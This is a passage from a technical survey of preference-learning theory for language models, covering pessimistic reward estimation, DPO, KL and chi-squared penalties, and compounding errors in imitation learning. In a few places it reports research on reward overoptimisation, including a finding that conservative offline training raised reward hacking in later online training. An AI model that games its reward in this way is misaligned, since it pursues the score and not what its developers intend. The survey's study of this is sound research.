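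### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues turn coverage into an algorithm with four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by minimising the comparison loss.
2. Build a confidence set containing all weights within a distance ρ of θ̂ in the data-weighted norm. The radius ρ is the estimation bound, C√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²), so the set contains the true weights θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
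3. Score each policy by its worst average reward, relative to v, over all weights in the set. Apart from the limit on the length of the weights, this worst case equals θ̂·u − ρK(π), the estimated reward minus a penalty for poor coverage.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Their Theorem 3.2 assumes a linear reward with known features, bounded weights and labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy π̂ then satisfies

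regret(π̂) ≤ 2ρ × K(π*).

To prove it, write S(π) for the pessimistic score and J′(π) for the true reward relative to v. The regret splits into three terms:

[J′(π*) − S(π*)] + [S(π*) − S(π̂)] + [S(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

- S(π̂) − J′(π̂) is at most zero, because S takes the minimum over a set that contains the true weights.
- S(π*) − S(π̂) is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest score.
- J′(π*) − S(π*) is at most 2ρK(π*). The true weights and the worst-case weights are each within ρ of θ̂, and each distance contributes at most ρK(π*).

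The bound depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, π*. With greedy selection, the term that compares π̂'s score with its true reward could be large and positive, since π̂ may have been chosen because its reward was overestimated. Pessimism keeps that term from increasing the bound, but it may underrate π*. The proof never uses the optimality of π*, so the same bound holds for the shortfall against any other policy, with K computed for that policy.

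The bound is still loose at realistic sizes. In the earlier case of 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, ρ was 1.9 with C = 1. Even with K = 1, the theorem's bound on regret is then 3.8, but regret can't exceed 2.

### The four actions again

In the four-action example, nearly all comparisons are between actions 1 and 2, a single one is between actions 2 and 3, and the best action, number 4, never appears. Ignoring the third feature, which is zero for every action, the covariance matrix has 1/n and (n − 1)/n on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With v = 0, which is action 3's feature vector, action 4 has K = √(n/(n − 1)), or almost exactly 1. (The paper prints the square of this number.)

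Action 4 is well covered because its reward is θ₂, and each comparison of actions 1 and 2 gives information about θ₂. Actions 1 and 2 appear in almost every comparison but are badly covered, because their rewards also depend on θ₁.

The table shows the scores after a misleading label, with n = 100,000 and a radius of 10/√n. The region within this radius contains the true weights well over 99.9% of the time here.

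| Action | True reward | Learned reward | K | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | 316 | −8.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | 316 | −8.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The penalty on actions 1 and 2 is about 10 for every n, because their K grows as fast as the radius shrinks. The penalty on action 4 falls like 1/√n. With fewer than about 10,000 comparisons, the pessimistic policy typically takes action 3 and loses 0.1, and with more it takes action 4. The radius in the theorem is much larger. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, it would be about 700/√n, and the policy would stay with action 3 until n reached about 50 million.

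Zhu and colleagues simulated the example 100 times at each sample size, from 10 to 500 comparisons. The pessimistic policy's regret shrank towards zero, but the greedy policy's did not.

This success depends on two choices, the first of which is the linear reward. If each action had its own free score, action 4 would be an isolated node in the comparison graph, and no amount of data would cover it.

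The other is the reference vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is action 2's. The best action's K is then about 316, and action 1 gets the highest pessimistic score, 0.07, whatever the single label is. The pessimistic policy loses 1.0 every time, more than the greedy policy loses on average. The theorem still holds, but its bound is useless because K(π*) is so large. Pessimism guarantees (with probability 1 − δ) a result at least as good as the reference, but here the reference is the worst of the four actions.

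### A limit for every algorithm

Could a cleverer method get more out of the same comparisons? Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues concerns all linear problems in which the best policy's K, with v = 0, is at most Λ. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², there are features for which every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times

Λ√(d/n)

on some problem of this kind.

The proof uses d/3 prompts with three answers each, A, B and C. With ten prompts (so d = 30) and 100,000 comparisons, labellers compare A with C 9,800 times and B with C 200 times for each prompt. The construction gives B a 2/Λ² share of the comparisons, so Λ = 10 here. A and B both beat C, but B may be slightly better or slightly worse than A.

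When choices are close to even, 200 comparisons measure B's reward with a standard error of about 0.14. If the rewards of A and B differ by 0.1, picking whichever looks better is wrong about a quarter of the time. A rule that favours either one does badly on problems where the other is better. The bound grows with d because this difficulty arises separately for each prompt.

The upper bound for pessimism depends on Λ, d and n in the same way, so no algorithm can improve on that dependence in the worst case, however much computing power it uses. Halving the worst-case regret requires either four times as many comparisons or a dataset with half the Λ. In the example, a developer could halve Λ by raising B's share from 2% to 8% without increasing the total number of labels.

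However, the bounds don't fully match, because only the upper bound contains 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a better method exists for problems with large reward gaps. It also permits much lower regret on problems easier than the worst case.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to trajectories and to any class of reward functions. Their confidence set contains every candidate reward whose log-likelihood on the data is within a fixed margin of the maximum. For each policy, they compute the difference between its average reward and that of a reference distribution of trajectories under every reward in the set, and take the smallest difference as the policy's score. They choose the policy with the highest score.

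The coefficient C_r measures coverage using a ratio of a candidate reward's errors. The numerator is the candidate's average error in the reward gap between the target policy and the reference, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error in the gaps between compared trajectories. C_r is the largest value of this ratio over all candidates, or zero if every value is negative. For linear rewards, C_r is at most K when the average in the denominator is taken over the data.

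Suppose the true reward is among the candidates, all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and the algorithm knows how actions change the state. (For text this is automatic, since writing a token simply appends it.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall against the target policy is then at most

C_r × κ × √(c ln(N/δ)/n),

where c is a constant, N measures the size of the reward class and κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max). If the reference is one of the policies that generated the data, the learned policy is at least as good as that policy whenever the confidence set contains the true reward.

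Long trajectories are difficult to cover. If the data-collecting policy takes the target policy's action half the time at each of 20 steps, each target action is only twice as common under the target policy as in the data, but the full target trajectory is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as common. The square of C_r determines how much data the guarantee needs. It can be as large as this trajectory ratio when the reward class is unrestricted, but a structured class can make it far smaller.

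Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of each step is not enough to guarantee a good policy. For example, suppose an agent chooses X or Y at each of two steps, and the data contain only the trajectories XY and YX, in equal numbers, so each action appears half the time at each step. In one possible world, every X earns 1 and every Y earns 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. XY and YX both earn 1 in either world, so labellers split evenly between them, and we cannot tell the worlds apart even with unlimited comparisons. But the best trajectory is XX in the first world and YY in the second, and choosing the wrong one loses 2 units of reward.

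Zhu and colleagues point out that pessimism is difficult to apply when labellers judge single actions by the total reward that would follow under optimal play. These comparisons give a confidence bound on the value of acting optimally, but pessimism needs a bound for every policy. Zhan and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the greedy policy in this setting if the data cover the states the best policy visits and the best action is seldom only slightly better than the others.

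### Substitutes for neural reward models

These algorithms don't run as written on a large neural network. The matrix M for a reward model with six billion trainable parameters would have 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. Zhan and colleagues also note that searching for the best worst-case policy is computationally hard in general. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations and regard the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF as one.

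The approximation closest to the theory freezes the network and treats only its last layer as uncertain. The reward is then linear in known features, and its estimated standard deviation is roughly the coverage coefficient divided by √n, up to a factor that depends on how evenly matched the compared answers are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar large-sample confidence bound in best-of-N sampling, where the answer with the highest lower bound is selected, and proves that the regret falls like 1/√n.

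Developers more commonly use ensembles, training several reward models and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. With best-of-N sampling, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging did when 25% of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

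Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. An imagined adversary may shift the distribution of an answer's reward downwards, but pays τ per unit of KL divergence for doing so. The worst-case reward is then

−τ ln(average of e^(−r/τ)).

This approaches the mean reward as τ grows and the lowest reward as τ approaches zero. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus (variance / 2τ).

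Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and the other two score it −1, for an average of 0.6. With τ = 1, the formula gives 0.18 and the variance rule gives 0.24. With τ = 0.1, the formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives −2.96, far below the lowest score. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five models. Hahami and colleagues offer theory without experiments, and they stress that the formula helps only if the spread of scores reflects how wrong the reward model is likely to be.

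Ensemble members can also make the same mistakes. In the four-action example, models that differed only in their random starting points would all reach the same wrong value of θ₁. Training each model on a random resample of the comparisons would help, because about 37% of the resamples would omit the misleading label.

Other recent methods avoid training several reward models:

- *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains one model to output a mean and a spread for each answer, and subtracts an uncertainty penalty during reinforcement learning.
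- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. A large prediction error marks an answer as unfamiliar and lowers its score in best-of-N sampling.
- *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of the rewards implied by several policies trained with direct preference optimisation.

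Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model. They start with an ordinary reward model, repeatedly sample several answers, and train the model to lower the score of its highest-scoring answer relative to a reference policy's answers. They keep the comparison loss in the objective, so the model can lower a score only where this is consistent with the data. On a summarisation task, best-of-N sampling beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty also performed well, even though it moved far from the data. Their theoretical guarantee, however, applies only to policies that the data cover.

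Conservative offline training doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking in later stages. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training of reasoning models increased reward hacking during later online training, when the models produced answers unlike those in the reward model's data.

Pessimism can also fail when every response has the same worst-case reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a problem in which good responses have a reward of 1 and bad ones have a reward of 0. For each good response, some reward function consistent with the data gives it a reward of 0. Every response therefore has a worst-case reward of 0, and the pessimistic rule provides no basis for choosing a good response over a bad one.

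## Policies kept close to a reference model

Developers of chat models rarely compute a lower confidence bound on the reward. They usually optimise the fitted reward without adjusting it for uncertainty, and rely on the KL penalty to limit the effect of its errors. The penalised problem has an exact solution, and the main theoretical disputes about it are over how badly errors in the reward affect that solution.

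### The penalised optimum

For a single prompt, the policy π maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Define Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) and a new policy

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

β ln Z − β KL(π, π_r).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π_r. So π_r is the unique optimum, and the objective for any other policy π is lower by β KL(π, π_r).

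Suppose there are three responses, and we know their true rewards exactly.

| Response | True reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 34% | 94.6% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5.2% |
| C | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |

With β = 1, the optimal policy gives B more often than A, although A is better. Its average true reward is 1.06, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy and 2 for always giving A. Its regret is therefore 0.94, even with no estimation error. With β = 0.25, the regret falls to 0.06.

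The regret of π_r is at most β ln(1/π_ref(a*)), where a* is the response with the highest true reward. This is because the policy that always gives a* has a KL divergence of ln(1/π_ref(a*)) from the reference, and π_r does at least as well on the penalised objective.

For long texts, this limit can be large. If the best answer has 300 tokens and the reference model gives each one a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, β would then have to be below about 0.003.

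### Training the policy directly

The formula for π_r can also be inverted to give the reward for which a given policy is optimal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this to train a policy without a separate reward model, a method usually called DPO.

With the prompt x written out, the reward behind an optimal policy π is

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

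Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But β ln Z(x) is a constant for each prompt, so it cancels in the comparison loss. If w is the preferred response and l the rejected one, the loss becomes

−ln σ(β ln(π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)) − β ln(π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x))).

Everything in this expression is a probability that a language model can compute. β ln(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. In the β = 1 column of the table, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77. Each is the true reward minus the same constant, ln Z = 0.77, so the gaps between them equal the gaps between the true rewards.

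A gradient step raises the log-probability of w and lowers that of l, with a larger step when the implicit reward ranks them wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. They also prove that the implicit reward can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can, since any reward function equals β ln(π/π_ref) for some policy, apart from a constant for each prompt. This assumes that the language model can represent that policy.

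### What finite data do to DPO

Suppose a labeller compares A with B once and prefers A. The loss keeps falling as π(A)/π(B) grows, so no finite ratio minimises it, just as no finite reward gap minimises the loss for an unrestricted reward model. With β = 0.1, predicting the label with 99% confidence requires a log-ratio gap of 46, which means the odds of A against B must be about 10²⁰ times their value under the reference policy.

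The KL penalty does not prevent this, because β appears in the DPO loss only as a multiplier. With a separate reward model, a developer can cap the scores. The optimal policy under the KL penalty then changes the reference model's odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^(range/β), where the range is the largest possible difference in score.

DPO also does not determine the probability of responses that are missing from the comparisons. Suppose labellers compare only A and B, enough times to establish that they prefer A 73% of the time. With β = 1, any policy with π(A)/π(B) = 0.906 minimizes the loss. The optimum in the table has this ratio, but so does a policy that gives A 4.8% of the time, B 5.2% and C 90%. This second policy has a lower average true reward (0.15) than the reference policy and gives A, the preferred response, less often.

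A simulation in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows this drift during training. It used 500 responses, each with its own score, and 10,000 comparisons sampled from half of them. As DPO training proceeded, the average probability of the other responses rose, even though the data contained no information about their quality.

The same movement can be useful if responses share features. In another simulation, 100 responses had rewards that were linear in 16 features, and the comparisons covered 50 responses whose features spanned the whole feature space. Training lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. A fall in the probability of preferred responses therefore does not by itself show that training has gone wrong.

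### Does direct training need broader coverage?

Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs much broader coverage than reward-based training with on-policy samples. In their counterexample, the reference policy produces only responses 1 and 2, never response 3. If the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2 are both 0.01 too low, the gap between them is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But with β = 0.1, the two probabilities add up to e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to response 3. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, so the penalised objective is minus infinity.

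As long as the learned rewards are finite, reward-based training can't give probability to a response that the reference model never produces, because the penalised optimum multiplies the reference probability of zero by a finite number. If every learned reward lies between −R and R, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. This bound holds because the policy must score at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, and its average learned reward can be at most 2R higher.

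Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned or implicit reward on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall on the penalised objective is at most of order

C_glo √ε for DPO, and C_KL √ε for reward-based training.

C_glo is the largest factor by which any policy can raise the probability of a response above its reference probability. C_KL is the same maximum taken only over policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, so it is never larger than C_glo.

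In practice the contrast is less sharp, because a language model normally gives every response some probability, so both constants are finite, though they can still be enormous. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻⁹⁴ or less, and C_glo is at least 10⁹⁴. Reward-based training with R = 1 and β = 0.1 can make a response e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as likely as before. The result also depends on the cap on learned rewards. Song and colleagues show that DPO would get the same guarantee if it could exclude all policies with a KL divergence above 2R/β.

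Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO, computed on responses sampled from the current policy during training, approximates this exclusion without new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

### A stronger penalty

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They measure regret on the true reward, without the penalty, against any policy that the data cover well.

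Their example has one prompt and four responses. Labellers compare n pairs drawn from the reference policy. The developer knows that the true reward is one of two functions, which differ only in which of two rare responses is good. With n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. If neither appears, both functions fit the data equally well, and the maximum-likelihood estimate may be the wrong one. The last two columns below show the resulting policies for β = 0.05.

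| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Fitted reward | KL penalty | Chi-squared and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 99.5% |
| Rare, good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Rare, bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Common, bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

Nobody can tell from the data which rare response is good, so the sensible baseline is a policy that always gives the decent response. Relative to that baseline, the KL-penalised policy has a regret of 0.48 and the other policy has a regret of 0.003. The KL-penalised policy has also reduced the probability of both responses that the labellers saw.

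Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, so for large w it grows faster than the KL divergence. If we penalise it instead of the KL divergence, the optimal w rises linearly with r/β instead of exponentially. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.05, a KL-penalised policy can make a response up to e²⁰ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty limits this factor to about 1 + 1/β = 21.

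A larger β helps the KL policy here. If we tune β separately for each penalty, the best regrets are about 0.030 and 0.003. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which DPO does badly for every β. They also show that adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, as several earlier methods do, doesn't solve the problem in general.

Chi-squared divergence suits this problem because it measures how far errors in the reward can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error in the learned reward, apart from the free constant, and let ε² be the average of e² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of |e| under π is at most

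ε √C(π), where C(π) is the average of w² under the reference policy.

C(π) equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. Suppose π̂ maximises the average learned reward minus β C(π), and compare it with any policy π₀:

1. The learned reward of π₀ exceeds that of π̂ by at most β C(π₀) − β C(π̂), because π̂ is optimal for the penalised learned reward.
2. Replacing learned rewards with true ones adds at most ε √C(π₀) + ε √C(π̂).
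3. The terms in π̂ add up to ε √C(π̂) − β C(π̂), which is never more than ε²/(4β), however badly the data cover π̂.

The shortfall against π₀ is therefore at most ε √C(π₀) + β C(π₀) + ε²/(4β). With β = ε/(2√C(π₀)), the bound equals 2ε √C(π₀), so it depends on the coverage of no policy other than π₀, as with pessimism.

To turn this into a practical algorithm, Huang and colleagues combine the chi-squared and KL penalties, as in the table's last column. The reward for which a policy is optimal is then β(w + ln w) plus a prompt constant. Their method, χPO, puts w + ln w in place of ln w in the DPO loss and clips large gaps. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, rewards lie between 0 and R, the policy class contains the penalised optimum, and no gap between implicit rewards exceeds V. For a suitable β, the shortfall is at most of order

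V e^(2R) √(C(π₀) ln(N/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of candidate policies.

The factor e^(2R) reflects how much harder it is to estimate rewards under Bradley-Terry when their range is wide. The best β also depends on C(π₀), which is unknown in advance, and choosing β without it replaces √C(π₀) with C(π₀) in the bound. For a policy that always gives one response, C is the inverse of that response's reference probability. It is 2 for the decent response in the example and 2,000 for the rare good one, so the method is unlikely to find excellent answers that the reference model rarely writes.

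### When the plain estimate is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer needs neither a confidence bound nor a new penalty, and can fit the reward by maximum likelihood and use the KL-penalised optimum for that estimate. This seems to contradict the discussion above. The paper calls the method greedy sampling, but the policy is random, with probabilities proportional to π_ref e^(r̂/β), unlike the greedy policy in the earlier examples.

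Their regret is the shortfall on the penalised objective, which equals β KL(π̂, π_r*), where π_r* is the penalised optimum for the true reward. When the error e is small, this is approximately

Var(e)/(2β),

with the variance taken under π_r*. Halving the error therefore divides the penalised regret by four. The squared error of a maximum-likelihood fit shrinks like 1/n, so the penalised regret does too. Without a penalty, a small error can reverse the order of two nearly tied responses, and the regret is then proportional to the error itself, which shrinks only like 1/√n.

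The four-action example shows how this is consistent with the greedy policy's failure. Nearly all its comparisons were between actions 1 and 2, which have true rewards of −0.9 and −1, and one misleading label made both look very good. Suppose the reference policy takes each action as often as it appears in the 100,000 comparisons, and β = 1. The penalised optimum for the true reward then takes action 1 about 52% of the time and action 2 about 48%, because the reference almost never takes the other two. The policy fitted after the misleading label takes them at nearly the same rates. Its penalised regret is about 0.00001, but both policies have a true regret of about 1.05. The plain estimate has low penalised regret here because the penalised optimum is itself a bad policy.

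For rewards between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the penalised regret is at most ε if the number of comparisons is at least

(6/β) e^(2/β + 1) × C ln(N/δ)/ε.

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C measures how well the data cover the reference policy, and equals 1 if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from that policy. With C = 1, N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, about 12,000 comparisons are needed for β = 1 and about 8 trillion for β = 0.1.

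Because of this dependence on β, the theorem doesn't solve the unpenalised problem. Any policy's true regret is at most its penalised regret plus β ln(1/π_ref(a*)). If the reference model gives the best response 1% of the time, keeping the second term below 0.05 requires a β of about 0.011, which makes the factor e^(2/β) about 10⁸⁰.

The guarantees are compatible because Wu and colleagues show that the penalised regret shrinks quickly with more data when β is fixed, while Huang and colleagues show what can go wrong when β has to be small. The exponential factor in Wu and colleagues' theorem comes from the large probability ratios that the chi-squared penalty rules out. Wu and colleagues collected new comparisons during training in their experiments, but used only six actions and β = 1, where these ratios are at most e. The plain estimate had slightly more regret in these experiments than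 methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

### Which route needs more data?

If both the reward class and the policy class are rich enough, reward fitting and DPO reach the same penalised optimum with unlimited data, but they can differ with limited data. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) compares them for linear rewards and log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in known features up to a normalising constant. The comparison assumes Bradley-Terry labels and exact optimisation, and measures regret on the true reward.

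With d features, the statistical part of the regret is of order √(d/n) for reward fitting and d/(βn) for DPO. Ignoring constants, DPO has the smaller statistical error once n exceeds d/β². For example, with d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the error is 0.1 for reward fitting, while for DPO it is 0.02 when β = 0.5, 0.1 when β = 0.1, and 1 when β = 0.01.

A large β also makes the penalised target worse, so DPO can't simply raise it. Balancing the two effects gives a β of order √(d/n), at which both routes have the same rate. But d counts reward features for reward fitting and policy features for DPO, which favours reward fitting when the reward is simpler than the policy. The full bounds also contain coverage factors that these rates leave out.

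Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use the penalised objective and ask what happens when a model class is too small. Their results for unlimited data are:

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the penalised optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | Reward fitting is at least as good, and sometimes better |
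| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | They tie if the classes are equivalent; otherwise either can win |

When only the policy class is too small, reward fitting still recovers the true reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the best available policy. DPO instead finds the policy whose implied preferences best match the labels, which may be a different policy. When only the reward class is too small, a separate reward model loses information that DPO could have used.

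Shi and colleagues also find a gap when both classes are large enough but the data are limited, because a policy that writes one token at a time must account for later rewards. Suppose β = 1 and neither of two possible first tokens earns any reward itself. After one of them, the reference model's continuation earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while after the other it always earns 0. The optimal policy must raise the odds of the token that can lead to a reward by a factor of (e + 1)/2, or about 1.86, whereas a reward model can give both tokens a score of zero.

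One example is a two-token task in which the first token's reward depends on only k of d features, but the policy's weights for that token depend on all of them. An estimator that favours sparse weights reduces the reward model's error to order √(k ln d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors in n. The error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order d/n. With d = 10,000, k = 10, n = 50,000 and constants set to 1, the two expressions are about 0.04 and 0.2.

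In this example, the theorem no longer shows an advantage for reward fitting beyond about 1.1 million comparisons, because the lower bound on DPO's error falls below the upper bound on reward fitting's error. A sparse estimator with error of order k ln d/n keeps the advantage but is much harder to compute. Both results concern a specially constructed problem, assume the estimators know the correct weights for the second token, and measure error on the compared pairs rather than regret.

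Shi and colleagues also trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the dataset shrank, on both overall preference and safety. They note that limited computing power restricted them to small models.

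## Compounding errors in imitation learning

Most of the results so far treat a whole answer as one action. But when a policy makes many decisions in a row, one bad decision can take it to a state its training data never covered, where more bad decisions are likely. The theory of this problem comes from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour.

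### The expert and the error rate

In this section, π* is the expert's policy, which may not be optimal. Behaviour cloning trains a policy π by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, using recordings of the states the expert visited and the actions it took there. We assume for now that the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

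The error rate ε is the probability that π chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the T steps of an episode and over the states that the expert visits. It is the test error on held-out recordings of the expert. A careful driver produces many recordings from the middle of the lane and almost none from the edge of the road, so a policy can have a tiny ε and still steer badly once it drifts to the edge.

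Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) stood for expected reward in earlier sections, but here it is the expected total cost of an episode, so a lower J is better.

### Why the extra cost can grow with T²

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning gets worse with the square of the episode's length. If π has error rate ε on the expert's states, then for any costs between 0 and 1,

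J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

To prove this, we start both policies in the same state and let chance events turn out the same way for both as long as they take the same actions. Let ε_t be the probability that π disagrees with the expert at the state the expert reaches in step t. These T probabilities average ε, so they add up to Tε.

1. The two policies visit the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they have disagreed by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, which is at most Tε.
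2. If they haven't disagreed by step t, that step costs both of them the same. If they have, the learner pays at most 1 more than the expert. The expected extra cost of step t is therefore at most Tε.
3. Adding this up over T steps gives T²ε.

If the errors are spread evenly over the episode, the chance in step 1 is at most tε, and the total is at most T(T + 1)ε/2, about half the bound. The extra cost can never exceed T, so the theorem is useful only if ε is below 1/T.

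### Two examples that reach the quadratic rate

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the cloned policy's cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. A policy has this cost if, for instance, it makes all its errors at the first step, with probability Tε, and then incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it has a 10% chance of incurring a total cost of 100, which adds 10 to its expected cost. When the expert's cost is zero, the cloned policy's cost equals the bound.

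Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. A model predicts a sequence one element at a time. During training it sees the correct previous element, and it gets the next one wrong with probability ε. When it runs on its own, it sees its own previous output instead, and the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be

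T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula fits a sequence such as 0, 1, 0, 1, in which each element determines the next. After one slip, the model keeps alternating from the wrong element, so its outputs stay wrong until another slip corrects them. The output at step t is wrong if the number of slips through step t is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Summing this over all T steps gives the formula.

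The table uses ε = 0.001.

| T | Mistakes if errors did not spread | Mistakes in the sequence example | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

At T = 100, the model makes 47 times as many mistakes as you would expect from its test error. The chance of a wrong output rises from 0.1% at the first step to 9.1% at the hundredth. In much longer sequences this chance levels off at 50%, so the total number of mistakes grows quadratically with T only while Tε is small.

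### When the expert can recover

The quadratic bound allows for the possibility that one mistake ruins the rest of the episode. Many mistakes are less serious. For example, a competent driver whose car is near the edge of the road can steer back within a few seconds. A cloned policy may be unable to, because the recordings contain few examples of steering back.

Let u be the largest extra cost of taking one wrong action and then letting the expert finish the episode. Ross and colleagues show that if π has an error rate of ε on the states that π itself visits, then

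J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof uses a series of mixed policies, where policy t follows π for the first t steps and the expert afterwards. Policy 0 is therefore the expert, and policy T is π. Policies t − 1 and t differ only in who acts at step t, in a state π has reached. Their costs differ only if π disagrees with the expert there, and then by at most u. Adding up the T differences gives at most u times the expected number of disagreements, or uTε.

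If u = 3, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.3, compared with 10 for the quadratic bound. But ε is now the error rate on the states the learner visits, which can't be measured from the expert's recordings. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again.

### DAgger

To get a low error rate on the learner's own states, a developer has to train on those states. An early method called forward training did this with a separate policy for each time step, each trained on the states that the earlier policies led to. This requires T policies, which is impractical for long tasks. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which trains a single policy in rounds:

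1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. The expert may take over at a random share of the steps, as long as this share shrinks towards zero over the rounds. This keeps early, poor policies from filling the dataset with irrelevant states.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each recorded state.
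4. Add these labelled states to the dataset, and train a new policy on all the data so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that repeatedly choose a policy, observe its loss and choose again. In each round, DAgger picks the policy with the lowest loss on all the data so far. If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature always above some fixed positive amount), the average loss of the N policies, each measured on the states it visits, soon approaches ε_N. This is the lowest average loss that any single candidate policy could have achieved on the states from all the rounds. At least one of the N policies does no worse than their average, so the uTε theorem applies to it.

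With unlimited episodes in each round and N of order uT, ignoring logarithms, some policy in the sequence has

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant.

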